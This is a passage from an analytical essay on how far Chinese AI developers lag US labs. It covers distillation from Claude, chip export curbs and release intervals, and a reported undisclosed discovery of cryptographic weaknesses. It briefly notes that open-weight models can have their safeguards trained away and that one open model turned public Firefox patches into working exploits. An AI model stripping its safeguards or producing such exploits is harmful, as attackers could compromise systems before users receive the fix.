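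Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited in Epoch AI's article, thinks 100 billion tokens could make a meaningful difference to the later stages of a model's training.

The accusation shows how hard it is for a company to sell access to an AI without letting rivals copy its skill. If Birch's owner is a customer, it can use each answer it buys from Alder to train Birch. Alder's owner can look for suspicious accounts and block them, but to prevent this copying completely, it would have to keep its best model for itself or for a few trusted customers. It would then lose the income that pays for much of its lead.

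By November 2026, American companies were blocking this route more aggressively, and the US government was restricting access to chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers had long relied on. Many had rented computing power in data centres outside China, a practice that a new Commerce Department rule was meant to limit. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule and the blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying flagship models, including GLM-5.5 from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu).

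In the model, fewer chips hurt a follower in every way. The follower can run fewer experiments, so q falls. It takes longer to train a model that uses a copied design, so L rises, and if it has to use smaller networks, p falls too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that the company Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

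A model that nobody replaces falls about one day further behind every day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later. By a rough calculation, if each new Kimi came out 64 days behind, the average lag would be about five months with a release every six months, and about eight months with one a year. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, similarly puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

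These forecasts can't yet be checked against the measured lags, because Kimi K3.1 Pro came out before the new rule. In the longer run, Chinese companies may smuggle chips, find other places to rent them, or buy better ones made in China. Epoch AI expected the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years and was much less sure about later. It also said the gap could widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same, because the leading companies can run more copies of the best AIs to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this feedback, which would appear in the model as a rising r for the leader alone.

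### Keeping a discovery secret

A discovery can also stay where it was made even when it would be easy to transfer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

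A weakness of this kind is declarative knowledge, which any cryptographer or capable AI could presumably check and use. If the companies published it, the delay might be only days, and almost nothing would be lost in copying. Only secrecy maintains the delay, and there is good reason for it, since attackers could use the weakness before everyone else had changed their systems. The companies also blocked a less direct way for such knowledge to spread by strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

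But secrecy only stops copying and doesn't affect q, the progress that others make on their own. In this case, two companies had already made such discoveries without copying each other. That suggests the findings depended more on how capable the models were than on one lucky idea, although the companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. The statement acknowledges that "American labs are not the only research labs".

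The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the 2012 Turing Award, had made this point a day earlier. Goldwasser (2026) wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI laboratories. She supports being careful about what to disclose and when, so that defenders have time to act, but she does not support slowing research, because that would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but the two separate discoveries support her argument.

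A warning can also give away part of the secret. The companies had to say that the weaknesses existed to explain why people should move to newer cryptography, so anyone who reads the warning knows that a search for them is likely to succeed. A more detailed disclosure, such as a public security fix, can also reveal where a weakness is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could use public fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

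The lags between companies give some idea of how long the secret might last. Anyone who has an open model's weights can train away its safeguards, which outsiders can't do to the companies' own models. If the best public models of December 2026 were skilled enough to find these weaknesses, open models might be able to find them three to eight months later, between March and August 2027. It will probably take longer, because the companies used stronger models that they have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI originally expected to take several years to move their own systems to the newer cryptography, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.
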